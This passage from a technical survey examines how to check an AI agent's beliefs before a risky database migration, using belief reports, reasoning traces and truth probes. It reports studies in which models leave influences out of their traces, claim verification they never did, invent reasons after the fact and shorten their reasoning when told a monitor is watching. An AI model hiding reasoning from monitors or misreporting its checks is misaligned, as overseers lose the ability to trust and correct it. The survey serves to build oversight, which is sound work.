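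Agreement between the agent's answer and its thought doesn't show that the belief drives the action. The same model produces both from the same history, so they can agree even if the action depends on something else. In the maze experiments of Okcu and colleagues, the agent's preferred move had usually settled well before its written thought reached a conclusion. Testing whether the agent uses the belief would mean changing the belief itself and seeing whether the action changes.

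Another experiment in the study comes closer to this. When the researchers added a correct description of the situation to the history, the agents' answers became correct and they completed more tasks. But the added text may have guided the agents' actions directly, rather than through whatever the question measures.

### Answers that change from turn to turn

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can remember something it never writes down. In a version of Twenty Questions, one model secretly chose one of ten numbers, or one of ten named things, and answered yes-or-no questions from another model. After every turn, the researchers copied the dialogue and asked in the copy which item the model had chosen. They numbered the items 0 to 9 so that the model could answer with a single token.

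Their main measure is the drift rate, the number of times the choice changed divided by the number of turns. They also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive turns,

*D* = Σₑ *P*ₜ(*e*) ln [*P*ₜ(*e*) / *P*ₜ₋₁(*e*)],

where *P*ₜ(*e*) is the probability of item *e* at turn *t*. It is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they shift.

| Model | Drift rate, numbers | Drift rate, named things |
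|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71% | 33% |

In most of these settings, the choice changed at least once in every game. The players' visible answers didn't always reveal the change. GPT-4o's choice changed in 43% of turns with numbers, but a model that checked GPT-4o's answers for contradictions found none.

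Some of the drift may reflect near-ties, where two items are almost equally likely and a tiny shift changes which one the model chooses. With named things, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its choice in 38% of turns, although the average divergence was only 0.09. A gate could detect a near-tie from token probabilities, but from the answer alone it would register a reversal.

The models may also never have made a choice, and just produced one whenever someone asked. Luo and colleagues found that the choice held steady only if the context stated it. This suggests that a gate should give more weight to answers about things the agent has read or written down. The migration agent has read a file that names the database. But if it has never considered whether another program still needs the old tables, its answer to that question may be made up on the spot, with no operative belief behind it. These models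 are fairly old and the game is artificial, so the drift rates may not carry over to current agents.

### How the wording changes the answer

A gate that asks "You're on the test copy, right?" encourages the agent to agree with the belief the gate is supposed to check. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) used wording to nudge six models toward or away from a position on moral dilemmas, the quality of answers and debate topics. The models mostly agreed more with a position when the wording favoured it. On the moral dilemmas, the wording affected Mistral's model about four times as much as Claude Sonnet. Opinions are probably easier to sway than a belief about a server's name.

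Challenging the agent is also risky. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the words "Are you sure?" led models to abandon correct answers. In others, models gave in more often to an opinion in the first person ("I think...") than to one in the third person. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that approving, critical and even irrelevant remarks all raised models' stated confidence and weakened its link to their token probabilities.

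Models are also more confident in claims that appear to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight chat models an answer to a multiple-choice question, either as the model's own message or as the user's. The models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer appeared as their own, depending on the form of the question. A gate could therefore present the premise as someone else's claim, but an agent that defers to users might then agree too readily. A neutral question, such as "Is the connection to the test copy or the live database?", seems safer, especially if the gate swaps the order of the options in a second copy.

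Stronger models are less sensitive to wording. Yamin and colleagues asked models for probabilities again, using a new prompt that explained how the answer would be scored. GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's answers changed about as much as when they were asked the original question again, while Llama 4 Scout's changed far more. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to take an action when the prompt described it as a bet. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

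### How far to trust stated confidence

A model's confidence is well calibrated if the claims it rates at 90% are true 90% of the time. Several studies measured this on different tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had models judge code changes made by an agent built on the same model. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked agents to predict their own success at command-line tasks before starting. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) collected confidence ratings from question-answering agents. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had a model pick 100 open conjectures that it expected to settle. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested models on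 images.

| Study | Model | Stated confidence minus actual success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 55 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | 38 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 34 |
| Suvarna and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 38 to 41 |
| Suvarna and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | 13 to 15 |
| Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 51 |
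| *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* | GPT-5.6 Sol, answers rated 90 or more | 16 |
| *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1 |
| *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* | Claude Fable 5 | −6 |

The figure for conjectures is partly a result of selection, because the model picked only problems where it gave itself at least a 50% chance. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on portraits and clearly overconfident as a question-answering agent, so good calibration on one task does not guarantee it on another. Other recent models are also well calibrated on simple judgements. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found a typical gap between confidence and accuracy of only about 7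 percentage points for Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5. "This is the test copy" is a simpler claim than "my code works", so agents may be better calibrated on it. However, *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools that fetch evidence, such as web search, make agents overconfident, and the migration agent got its false belief from a file it had fetched.

Overconfidence of this size could change whether the agent runs the migration. In the question-answering study, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers in the top confidence band had an average rating of 98.5%, but only 83% of them were correct. A gate that used 98.5% as the probability would run the migration, since that is above the 96% threshold. If the true probability were 83%, running it would have an expected value of 0.83 × 10 − 0.17 × 90 = −7, compared with 6 for asking.

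If an agent is overconfident by a consistent amount, the gate can adjust for it. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence ratings to match its record, which cut the average gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to 1. But the ratings hardly separated good code from bad, with an AUROC of 0.58, and rescaling can't improve that because it doesn't change their order.

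A low rating may also mean that the model is inclined to withhold the answer, rather than that it believes the answer is probably false. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered questions, rated their confidence, and then decided whether to give each answer to a user or withhold it. In four models without reasoning, the ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. The ratings' AUROC for correctness was 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities.

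This matters less for a belief check, because the gate gets the truth from outside evidence and the agent's answer mainly has to show what the agent is prepared to act on. Stated confidence may be a fairly good guide to that, although deciding whether to withhold an answer is much simpler than deciding whether to run a command.

### When asking corrects the agent

Asking an agent what it believes can prevent a mistake even when the question changes the belief it was meant to measure. If the migration agent has seen the live server's name and failed to use it, a question about the connection may prompt it to look back and withdraw the command. Its answer would not reveal which belief led to the original proposal, but the tables would remain intact.

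There is some evidence that agents do better when asked to state their beliefs. *Seeing Isn't Believing* had agents predict the result of an action, compare the prediction with what they saw, and write down an updated belief before acting again. Success rates rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points with prompting alone and 10.4 with training. Extra thinking alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. In one comparison, agents that followed these steps succeeded in 49.8% of tasks, while agents told to reflect several times wrote more but succeeded in 46.3%.

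Matsnev had agents rate their confidence in the next action separately from their doubt about whether the user's request was complete, and made them ask the user when that doubt was high. In household tasks where half the requests lacked necessary details, this improved the F1 score, which here combines asking when needed and not asking otherwise, by 73% over a single confidence rating. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) found that models trained to state their confidence began to check their work when their confidence was low, without being trained to check.

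The wording of a reviewer's instructions can also help it find a mistake. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' cases, a reviewer gave a one-line code change an 85% chance of working. A reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would drop the new field, and gave the change a 25% chance. The change failed. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction to look for bugs lowered confidence in good and bad code about equally, so a gate that used this instruction with a fixed threshold would also block more sound actions.

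A gate can get both benefits by asking first in a copy of the context, to record the belief, and then in the running context if the answer conflicts with the action or the evidence. Asking won't correct an agent that has seen only the outdated configuration file, because when it looks back it will find the same file.

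## Does the reasoning trace state the premises of the action?

A reasoning trace has an advantage over a report because the agent writes it anyway, without a question that might sway the answer. But the gate can only test premises that the trace contains, and traces often omit things that influenced the model.

### Extracting premises from a trace

A gate that reads traces has to pick out the factual claims, link them to the tool call and test them. Suppose the migration agent writes this before it proposes `migrate --apply`:

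> The configuration file names the test copy, so it's safe to apply the script. I've confirmed that no other program uses the old tables. I should keep the final summary short.

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing errors in reasoning traces, which includes a method for picking out claims. A model labels a step as verifiable if it contains at least one claim that outside facts or logic could confirm or refute. Plans, opinions and hedges don't count. This rule would keep the agent's first two sentences and discard the last.

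Claims are easiest to link to a call when the call has explicit arguments. In a payment, for example, every name and amount should have a source. *CAST* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents, uses a checker to test whether each argument rests on something the user or a tool supplied. The checker is instructed not to accept unsupported claims by the agent. The migration call is harder to link to claims because it doesn't name a database. The gate needs the information that `--apply` acts on whatever database the connection leads to, which is why the claim about the test copy matters.

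The gate can then compare the claims with the agent's own history. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) has a model do this for each of an agent's thoughts. The model flags a thought if it states a specific fact that the evidence so far lacks or contradicts, but lets plans and reasonable inferences pass. For the migration, the gate also needs fresh checks:

| Premise | In the trace? | Agent's history | Fresh check |
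|---|---|---|---|
| The connection leads to the test copy | Yes | The configuration file supports it | False |
| No other program needs the old tables | Yes, as "confirmed" | The agent never looked | Needs a search of the code |
| A complete, recent backup exists | No | A schedule lists a nightly backup | False |
| The script is the intended version | No | Nothing | Needs a question to the user |

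The claim about the connection is false, even though it agrees with the history. The claim about other programs has no support, because the agent never searched for them. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for evaluating agents, calls this "fabricated verification". A gate should treat such a claim as unchecked.

The agent never mentions a backup in its trace, so a gate that tests only stated claims would not check the backup log. It would still protect the tables here, because it would find that the claim about the connection is false and stop the migration. But if the agent had written only "Everything is ready, so I'll apply the migration", the gate would have had nothing to test. A gate therefore needs its own list of premises for each kind of write, and can use the trace to add to that list.

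Extracting premises from free text also introduces errors. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) compared the decisions that poker-playing agents stated with the moves they made. A simple program that searched for phrases such as "should raise" found a mismatch in 26.4% of the Claude Haiku 4.5 decisions it could read, because the agent often mentioned several moves in passing and the program picked the wrong one. When the agent wrote its decision on a labelled line, the mismatch was 0.7%. A migration trace could similarly contain "if this were the live database" even though the agent believes it isn't. A gate could have the agent list its premises on labelled lines, but that list would be a report, with the same weaknesses as other reports.

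Even with perfect extraction, a trace can omit a premise, state it correctly while the agent acts against it, or state it falsely.

### Omitted premises

Researchers have studied omissions from reasoning traces mainly by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Each hint points to one answer, for example by saying that a professor favors it. If the hint changes the model's answer, the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

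*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models and six kinds of hint. The share of cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer least often, in 35.5% of cases. These rates depend partly on how the cases are classified, since three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

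A follow-up by the same researcher, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the trace with the final answer that a user sees. Among 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint, words related to the hint appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the trace in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. The share of cases with such words only in the trace varied widely:

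| Model | Hint appears only in the trace |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.7% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 32.2% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 32.6% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 36.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 58.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 84.6% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 94.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the best record in *Lie to Me*, yet its final answers almost never mentioned the hint. A gate should therefore read the trace rather than the explanation the agent gives the user. But the word search is crude, because it counted words such as "source" and "pattern", which can turn up in a long trace for other reasons. A model can also mention a hint without recognising that the hint decided its answer.

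Asking the agent about its reasoning afterwards doesn't fill the gaps in its trace. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into the traces of three models, such as an instruction to leave Einstein off a list of great scientists. Without these insertions, the models included the expected name over 99% of the time. When the inserted sentence gave an absurd reason (hatred of humans), DeepSeek-R1 included the name 26% of the time and two Qwen3 models about 8%. Asked why the name was missing, the models disclosed the inserted reason in only 1% to 18% of cases and usually made up a more respectable one. When the inserted reason was plausible, they disclosed it in 14% to 71% of cases.

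*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint experiments are too harsh, because a model's computation may not fit into a step-by-step narrative, so a trace can leave out a hint without being unfaithful. This is a fair defence of the models, but a gate still can't extract a premise that is missing from the trace. A better reason for optimism is that an agent may be more likely to write about its choice of database than about a hint, since the choice is part of the migration itself and a hint is side information. The hint experiments don't show how often agents omit the premises of their tool calls.

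### Reasoning Theater

A model may also settle on an answer before it writes most of its trace. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Theater* with two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its final answer but keeps writing without revealing it.

The models answered multiple-choice questions from two tests. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU test, covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that take several steps of reasoning. At many points in each trace, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

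- An attention probe read the activations for all the text so far. It learned which tokens to weight most heavily, since the answer may be decodable at different places in different traces. Ordinary probes that read one token at a time did little better than guessing.
- Forced answering made the model choose A, B, C or D immediately, with no further reasoning.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the trace so far. It named the answer the model had settled on, or replied "N/A" if the text didn't show one.

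On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, but the text monitor matched their accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

The researchers expressed this difference as a performativity rate. They measured how steeply each method's accuracy rose along the trace, and calculated

*P* = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

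over segments that each covered 5% of the trace. In an invented example, the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 75% to 95% over a whole trace and the monitor's from 30% to 95%. The slopes are 0.20 and 0.65, so *P* is 0.45. If both rose at the same pace, *P* would be zero. The measured values were:

| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
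| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's score of 0.417 on easy questions means that its activations contained the answer long before its text did. Its score of 0.012 on hard questions means that the answer emerged in both at about the same pace. GPT-OSS's score of 0.227 shows that a hard test doesn't guarantee this.

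Difficulty also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test with smaller models trained to imitate R1. The smaller the model, the less accurately a probe could predict its answer at the start, and the smaller the early gap between probe and monitor. As models improve, they find more tasks easy, and more of their reasoning may become performative.

The premise "this is the test copy" resembles an MMLU question because the agent only has to recall a line from the configuration file. The agent may accept the premise before writing anything and never state it.

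Reasoning that continues after the model becomes confident can still be useful. In one MMLU question about Python, the probe showed 90% confidence in an answer that was right only for an older version of the language. At step 38, the trace mentioned the newer version, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer. Such corrections seem to be uncommon on easy questions. When the researchers stopped R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence, it kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens.

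Expressions of doubt in a trace are a modest sign of real uncertainty. The probe's confidence never fell below 90% in 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU. In those traces, 2.0% of steps contained a reconsideration, a sudden realisation or a backtrack, compared with 4.5% in the others. The researchers found no consistent link between when such steps appeared and when the probe's prediction shifted.

The delay does little harm to a gate, which reads the trace only once it is finished. The bigger concern, from the maze experiments, is that late text may not show what the choice was based on. *Reasoning Theater* also tracks only the final answer, so a trace could give its answer late and still state every premise behind it.

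### Premises stated but not used

An agent can write down a correct premise and then act against it. *Mind the GAP* (2026) looks for an extreme form of this, in which a model explicitly mentions a risk in its trace and makes the forbidden tool call anyway.

In Wang's poker experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the price of staying in, the rule it was applying and its decision. Of its 653 wrong decisions, 37.8% involved a bad estimate, 33.4% broke the rule it had just stated, and the rest were borderline. In one case the agent estimated a 42% chance of winning and stated a rule that required it to raise if that chance was above about 22%, but it didn't raise. The agent was too cautious in almost all the cases where it broke its rule, and telling it to apply the rule mechanically halved the number of these cases. Broken rules made up only 8% of the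 errors by DeepSeek's reasoning model.

A gate that only tests facts would catch the bad estimates but miss the broken rules. The gate also has to compare what the agent states with what the action presupposes, as with reports.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) studied the same problem in a setting closer to the migration. Agents had to move unlocked log files to an archive without touching locked ones. Sometimes an agent received a message that a file's lock had flipped. The message didn't give the new state, so the agent had to work it out from the history.

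Giving a model the correct state was not enough to keep it from targeting locked files. In one test, Qwen3-8B received an accurate table of all the locks just before its command but had no chance to reason. Of its 101 attempts to move or delete a file, 32 targeted a locked one. When the model did its own reasoning first, 3 of 52 attempts did.

Mouseli and Moayedi also swapped traces between two versions of the history that differed only in whether one file was locked. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it used its own reasoning, but it did so in 43 of 114 cases when given a trace written for the version where the file was unlocked. This matches the maze experiments of Okcu and colleagues, where the model tended to follow reasoning that wasn't its own. But when Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the sentences that stated the lock, the move changed in one case. The action seems to follow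 the plan in the trace more than the facts stated alongside it.

A gate that finds a false premise should therefore discard the trace, supply the new evidence and have the agent reason again, rather than just correct the premise in the trace and let the agent continue.

### Premises stated falsely

A gate that reads traces works best when the agent sincerely believes a false premise and writes it down. Mouseli and Moayedi report 75 cases in which an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked and a new event then locked it. Even with fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 21 of those cases, and each time its trace contained the conclusion that the file was unlocked. A gate could have extracted that claim, checked the lock and stopped all 21 moves.

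The trace has to be fresh, however. When the model kept its old notes but didn't reason again, it moved the newly locked file in 31 of the 75 cases, compared with 10 when the notes were missing. If the migration agent noted an hour ago that it was on the test copy, the gate shouldn't treat that note as the agent's current belief, let alone as evidence.

An agent may state a false premise with no sign of doubt. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of models and agent software on tasks with serious consequences. Agents sometimes went ahead when the researchers withheld the decisive evidence, and they reacted more to a conflicting claim from the requester than to missing evidence. A gate should therefore not rely on words like "probably" to find the premises that need testing.

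Conversely, a trace can contain false statements and still lead to the right result. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, 2026) trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems, where a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. In more than half of those traces, the arithmetic was right but some steps used the wrong quantities. These models are much smaller than those that run agents, but a gate that blocked an action over any false sentence could still have a high false-block rate.

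The gate should test only the claims that the action depends on, but the reasoning trace doesn't always show which ones those are. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a reasoning step by how much it changed the probability that the model would reach its eventual answer. They estimated this probability by restarting the model 50 times from each point in the trace. In one geometry problem, two similar-looking steps both suggested that there might be an error. One left the probability unchanged, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. Capable language models that judged importance from the text alone beat a simple baseline, but fell well short of what was achievable.

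### When traces are most informative

Many of the discouraging results concern faithfulness, meaning that a trace reflects the computation behind the answer. A gate mainly needs monitorability, meaning that someone reading the trace can detect what they are looking for. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that one can occur without the other. In one experiment, a monitor could tell whether a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, although seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. In another, on security flaws in code, the internal evidence was good but the monitor did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

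The strongest case for reading traces comes from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR. Researchers gave models maths problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others took several steps to decipher. If a model solved a problem, it must have used the clue.

METR examined 21,272 attempts in which the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning, and found only three where the trace plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the model working it out. A separate model that read only the problem, the trace and the answer detected 99.3% of all clue use and cleared 96.2% of the attempts without a clue. In a gate, this would be a miss rate of 0.7% and a false-block rate of 3.8%. Detection stayed at about 99% even for clues that the models could use without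 written reasoning.

Other evidence also supports relying on traces for hard tasks. METR (2025) describes Google DeepMind experiments in which models that had to hide part of their reasoning from a monitor struggled when the task required them to reason in writing. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark where monitoring worked better when the planted information shaped the intermediate reasoning than when it mainly affected the final response. In Du and colleagues' experiments, traces almost always contained at least one step that changed the likely answer on the hardest maths problems, but did so less often on easier ones. In Mouseli and Moayedi's file system, written reasoning cut the share of Qwen3-8B's attempts that broke a lock from 22.8% to about 2%, so the model clearly needed it to avoid most of these violations.

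The migration agent's trace would therefore probably show how it worked out which database was live if it had to combine several messages, but might not mention the database if it only recalled one line of a file. METR's results for easy clues are encouraging, but its detector had an easier job than a belief check. The trace of a model solving a hard maths problem looks quite different from the trace of one taking the answer from a clue, while a trace that rests on an unspoken assumption about a server may look ordinary.

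The models METR studied date from 2025, and newer ones may need written reasoning less. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) examines what the leading developers disclose. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra and said the model could do many more tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than earlier models, although its traces remain readable.

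By OpenAI's definition, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, the decrease is in how much incriminating information about misbehaviour the traces contain. It therefore doesn't directly measure honest mistakes, which an agent has no reason to hide. But an agent that can work out more without writing it down will probably leave more premises unstated, whatever its motives. A gate might also work better if the agent isn't told about it, because OpenAI found, as quoted by Gizmodo, that telling Astra about a monitor can make it shorten its trace disproportionately.

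### Access to the trace

Many companies that run agents can't read the full trace. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of methods for governing deployed AI systems, OpenAI returns only summaries of its models' reasoning. Google's Vertex AI displays the full reasoning in its own console but gives other programs only a cryptographically signed token. Anthropic offers a mode that returns the raw trace.

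Davies and Bearman point out that developers have reasons to withhold raw traces. Competitors could train their own models on them, and the traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman recommend access for qualified outsiders such as accredited researchers and governments, which wouldn't help an ordinary company that wants to check its own agent before a migration.

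A summary is a risky substitute for the full trace because it may omit the short remark about the test copy that the gate needs. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites an evaluation in which how useful summaries and traces were for predicting correctness depended on how capable the reader was and whether the reader also saw the prompt. Some commercial gates don't read the trace at all. A company that wants a gate to read full traces has to choose a provider that returns them or run an open-weight model itself.

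## Can a probe tell whether the model takes a statement to be true?

An agent may treat the claim "this is only the test copy" as true without ever writing it in its reasoning trace, and its activations may show this. A gate could read the activations with a truth probe, a classifier trained on true and false statements, instead of relying on what the agent writes. A company could do this only with a model whose activations it can read, such as an open-weight model on its own computers.

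### Building a truth probe

To build a probe, researchers start with statements they know to be true or false and label them accordingly. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They trained their probe on 70% of these and kept the rest for testing.

The builder then runs the model on every statement and records the activations at one layer and one token. Builders usually choose the last token, here the full stop, because a language model processes text from left to right, so only the last token's activations can depend on the whole sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in this study, each of the 32 layers produces 4,096 numbers at that token for each statement.

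Next, the builder looks for a direction that separates the lists for true statements from those for false ones. The simplest method is the difference of means,

*w* = *m*(true) − *m*(false),

where *m*(true) is the average list for true statements and *m*(false) the average for false ones. The score of a new statement with activations *h* is *w* · *h*, which means multiplying each number in *w* by the matching number in *h* and adding up the products. The main alternative is logistic regression, which gives a number between 0 and 1:

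*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*w* · (*h* − *μ*))),

where *μ* is the average over all training statements. Training adjusts *w* until the values of *p* fit the labels as closely as possible.

Finally, the probe needs a threshold. For a difference-of-means probe, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) sets it halfway between the average scores of the true and false statements.

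The arithmetic is easy to follow for an invented model with only two activations per token:

| Statement | Label | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (4, 7) | 58 |
| Lima is in Peru | True | (6, 5) | 54 |
| Paris is in Peru | False | (2, 1) | 14 |
| Lima is in France | False | (0, −1) | −6 |

The activations average (5, 6) for the true statements and (1, 0) for the false ones, so *w* = (4, 6). The first score is 4 × 4 + 6 × 7 = 58. The average scores are 56 and 4, so the threshold is 30. If "Rome is in Italy" produces the activations (5, 4), it scores 44 and the probe classifies it as true. Suppose logistic regression had instead produced the weights (0.4, 0.6). The activations for "Rome is in Italy" differ from the overall average of (3, 3) by (2, 1), so *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4)), or about 80%.

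A probe's good results on held-out sentences of the same kind it was trained on are weak evidence that the model takes those sentences to be true or false. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated a network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe could recover two hidden quantities from it almost perfectly, even though the network had never been trained. They worked with simulations and image models, but the reason is general. When a network has enough varied activations, some linear combination of them will approximate almost any quantity. Testing the probe on statements unlike those it was trained on is more informative.

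### Early probes and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell applied this kind of probe to language models in 2023, using a small neural network as the classifier. Collin Burns and colleagues found a way to do without labels. They added "True" and "False" to each statement and searched for a direction along which the two versions consistently received opposite scores.

Levinstein and Herrmann object that Azaria and Mitchell's probe fails on negated sentences and may track something other than truth. Both objections also apply to the method without labels.

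Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark answered part of this with a difference-of-means probe and a wider set of tests. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the probe did worse than logistic regression on a model with 7 billion parameters but about as well on models with 13 and 70 billion.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes with a classifier that uses only the wording of the statements. When trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish translations, the wording classifier was right 49% of the time and the probes 97%, which is hard to explain by surface features. But the probes trained on "larger than" did badly on "smaller than". The probe for the 13-billion-parameter model was right 7% of the time, which means it separated true from false statements quite well but had them the wrong way round. The probe for the 70-billion-parameter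 model was right 55% of the time.

Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed an explanation in 2024. They modelled the activations of a statement as

*a* = *μ* + *τt*_G + *τpt*_P,

where *τ* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction *t*_G always points from false to true. The polarity-dependent direction *t*_P points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

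The invented model fits this formula with *μ* = (3, 3), *t*_G = (2, 0) and *t*_P = (0, 3). "Paris is not in Peru" is true and negated, so its activations would be around (5, 0). The probe scores it 20, below the threshold of 30, and classifies it as false. "Paris is not in France" would be around (1, 6) and score 40, so the probe classifies it as true. If the builder adds negated sentences to the training data, the average true statement becomes (5, 3) and the average false one (1, 3). The new direction, (4, 0), leaves out the polarity-dependent part, so the probe classifies both affirmative and negated sentences correctly.

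Poulis and colleagues showed that this problem depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities was almost perfect on other affirmative sentences from layer 4 onward. On negated sentences, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both.

The relative importance of the two directions changed across layers. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in deeper layers the general direction accounted for the larger share. Bürger's two directions may therefore describe an intermediate stage of the model's processing. Testing only affirmative sentences would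 not reveal a reason to avoid layer 7.

Choosing a later layer and more varied training data doesn't always solve the problem. Mishra and colleagues found that their medical probes systematically failed to class correct sentences as true when they contained an explicit negation. This could affect the migration, since one of its premises is that *no* other program still needs the old tables. A gate could also run the probe on the affirmative version, "another program still needs the old tables". If the probe classes both versions as true, its readout is unusable.

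### True, false or neither

An ordinary truth probe has to call every statement true or false, even if the model has no basis for either. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, define three cases. Let *K* be the knowledge a model acquired in training, φ a statement and ¬φ its negation. For the model, the statement is

- true if *P*(φ | *K*) ≥ ζ,
- false if *P*(¬φ | *K*) ≥ ξ,
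- neither if both probabilities fall below their thresholds ζ and ξ.

Some researchers argue that most probes rest on three mistaken assumptions: that true and false are opposite ends of a single line, that labels based on human knowledge match the model's knowledge, and that the final token carries the signal. The third assumption could fail for a sentence like "The city of Riga is in Latvia." The sentence can't be judged true or false before the word "Latvia", and the model may not carry the result forward to the full stop.

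Their own probe, sAwMIL, therefore looks at every token. It consists of three classifiers, one each for "true", "false" and "neither". In training, each classifier first looks for the tokens that best set its class apart from the other two, and the method keeps only strong candidates from the part of the sentence that settles its truth. The classifier then trains again on those tokens. A last step rescales the three scores and turns them into probabilities:

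*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

With invented scores of 2 for true, 0 for false and 1 for neither, the probabilities are 67%, 9% and 24%.

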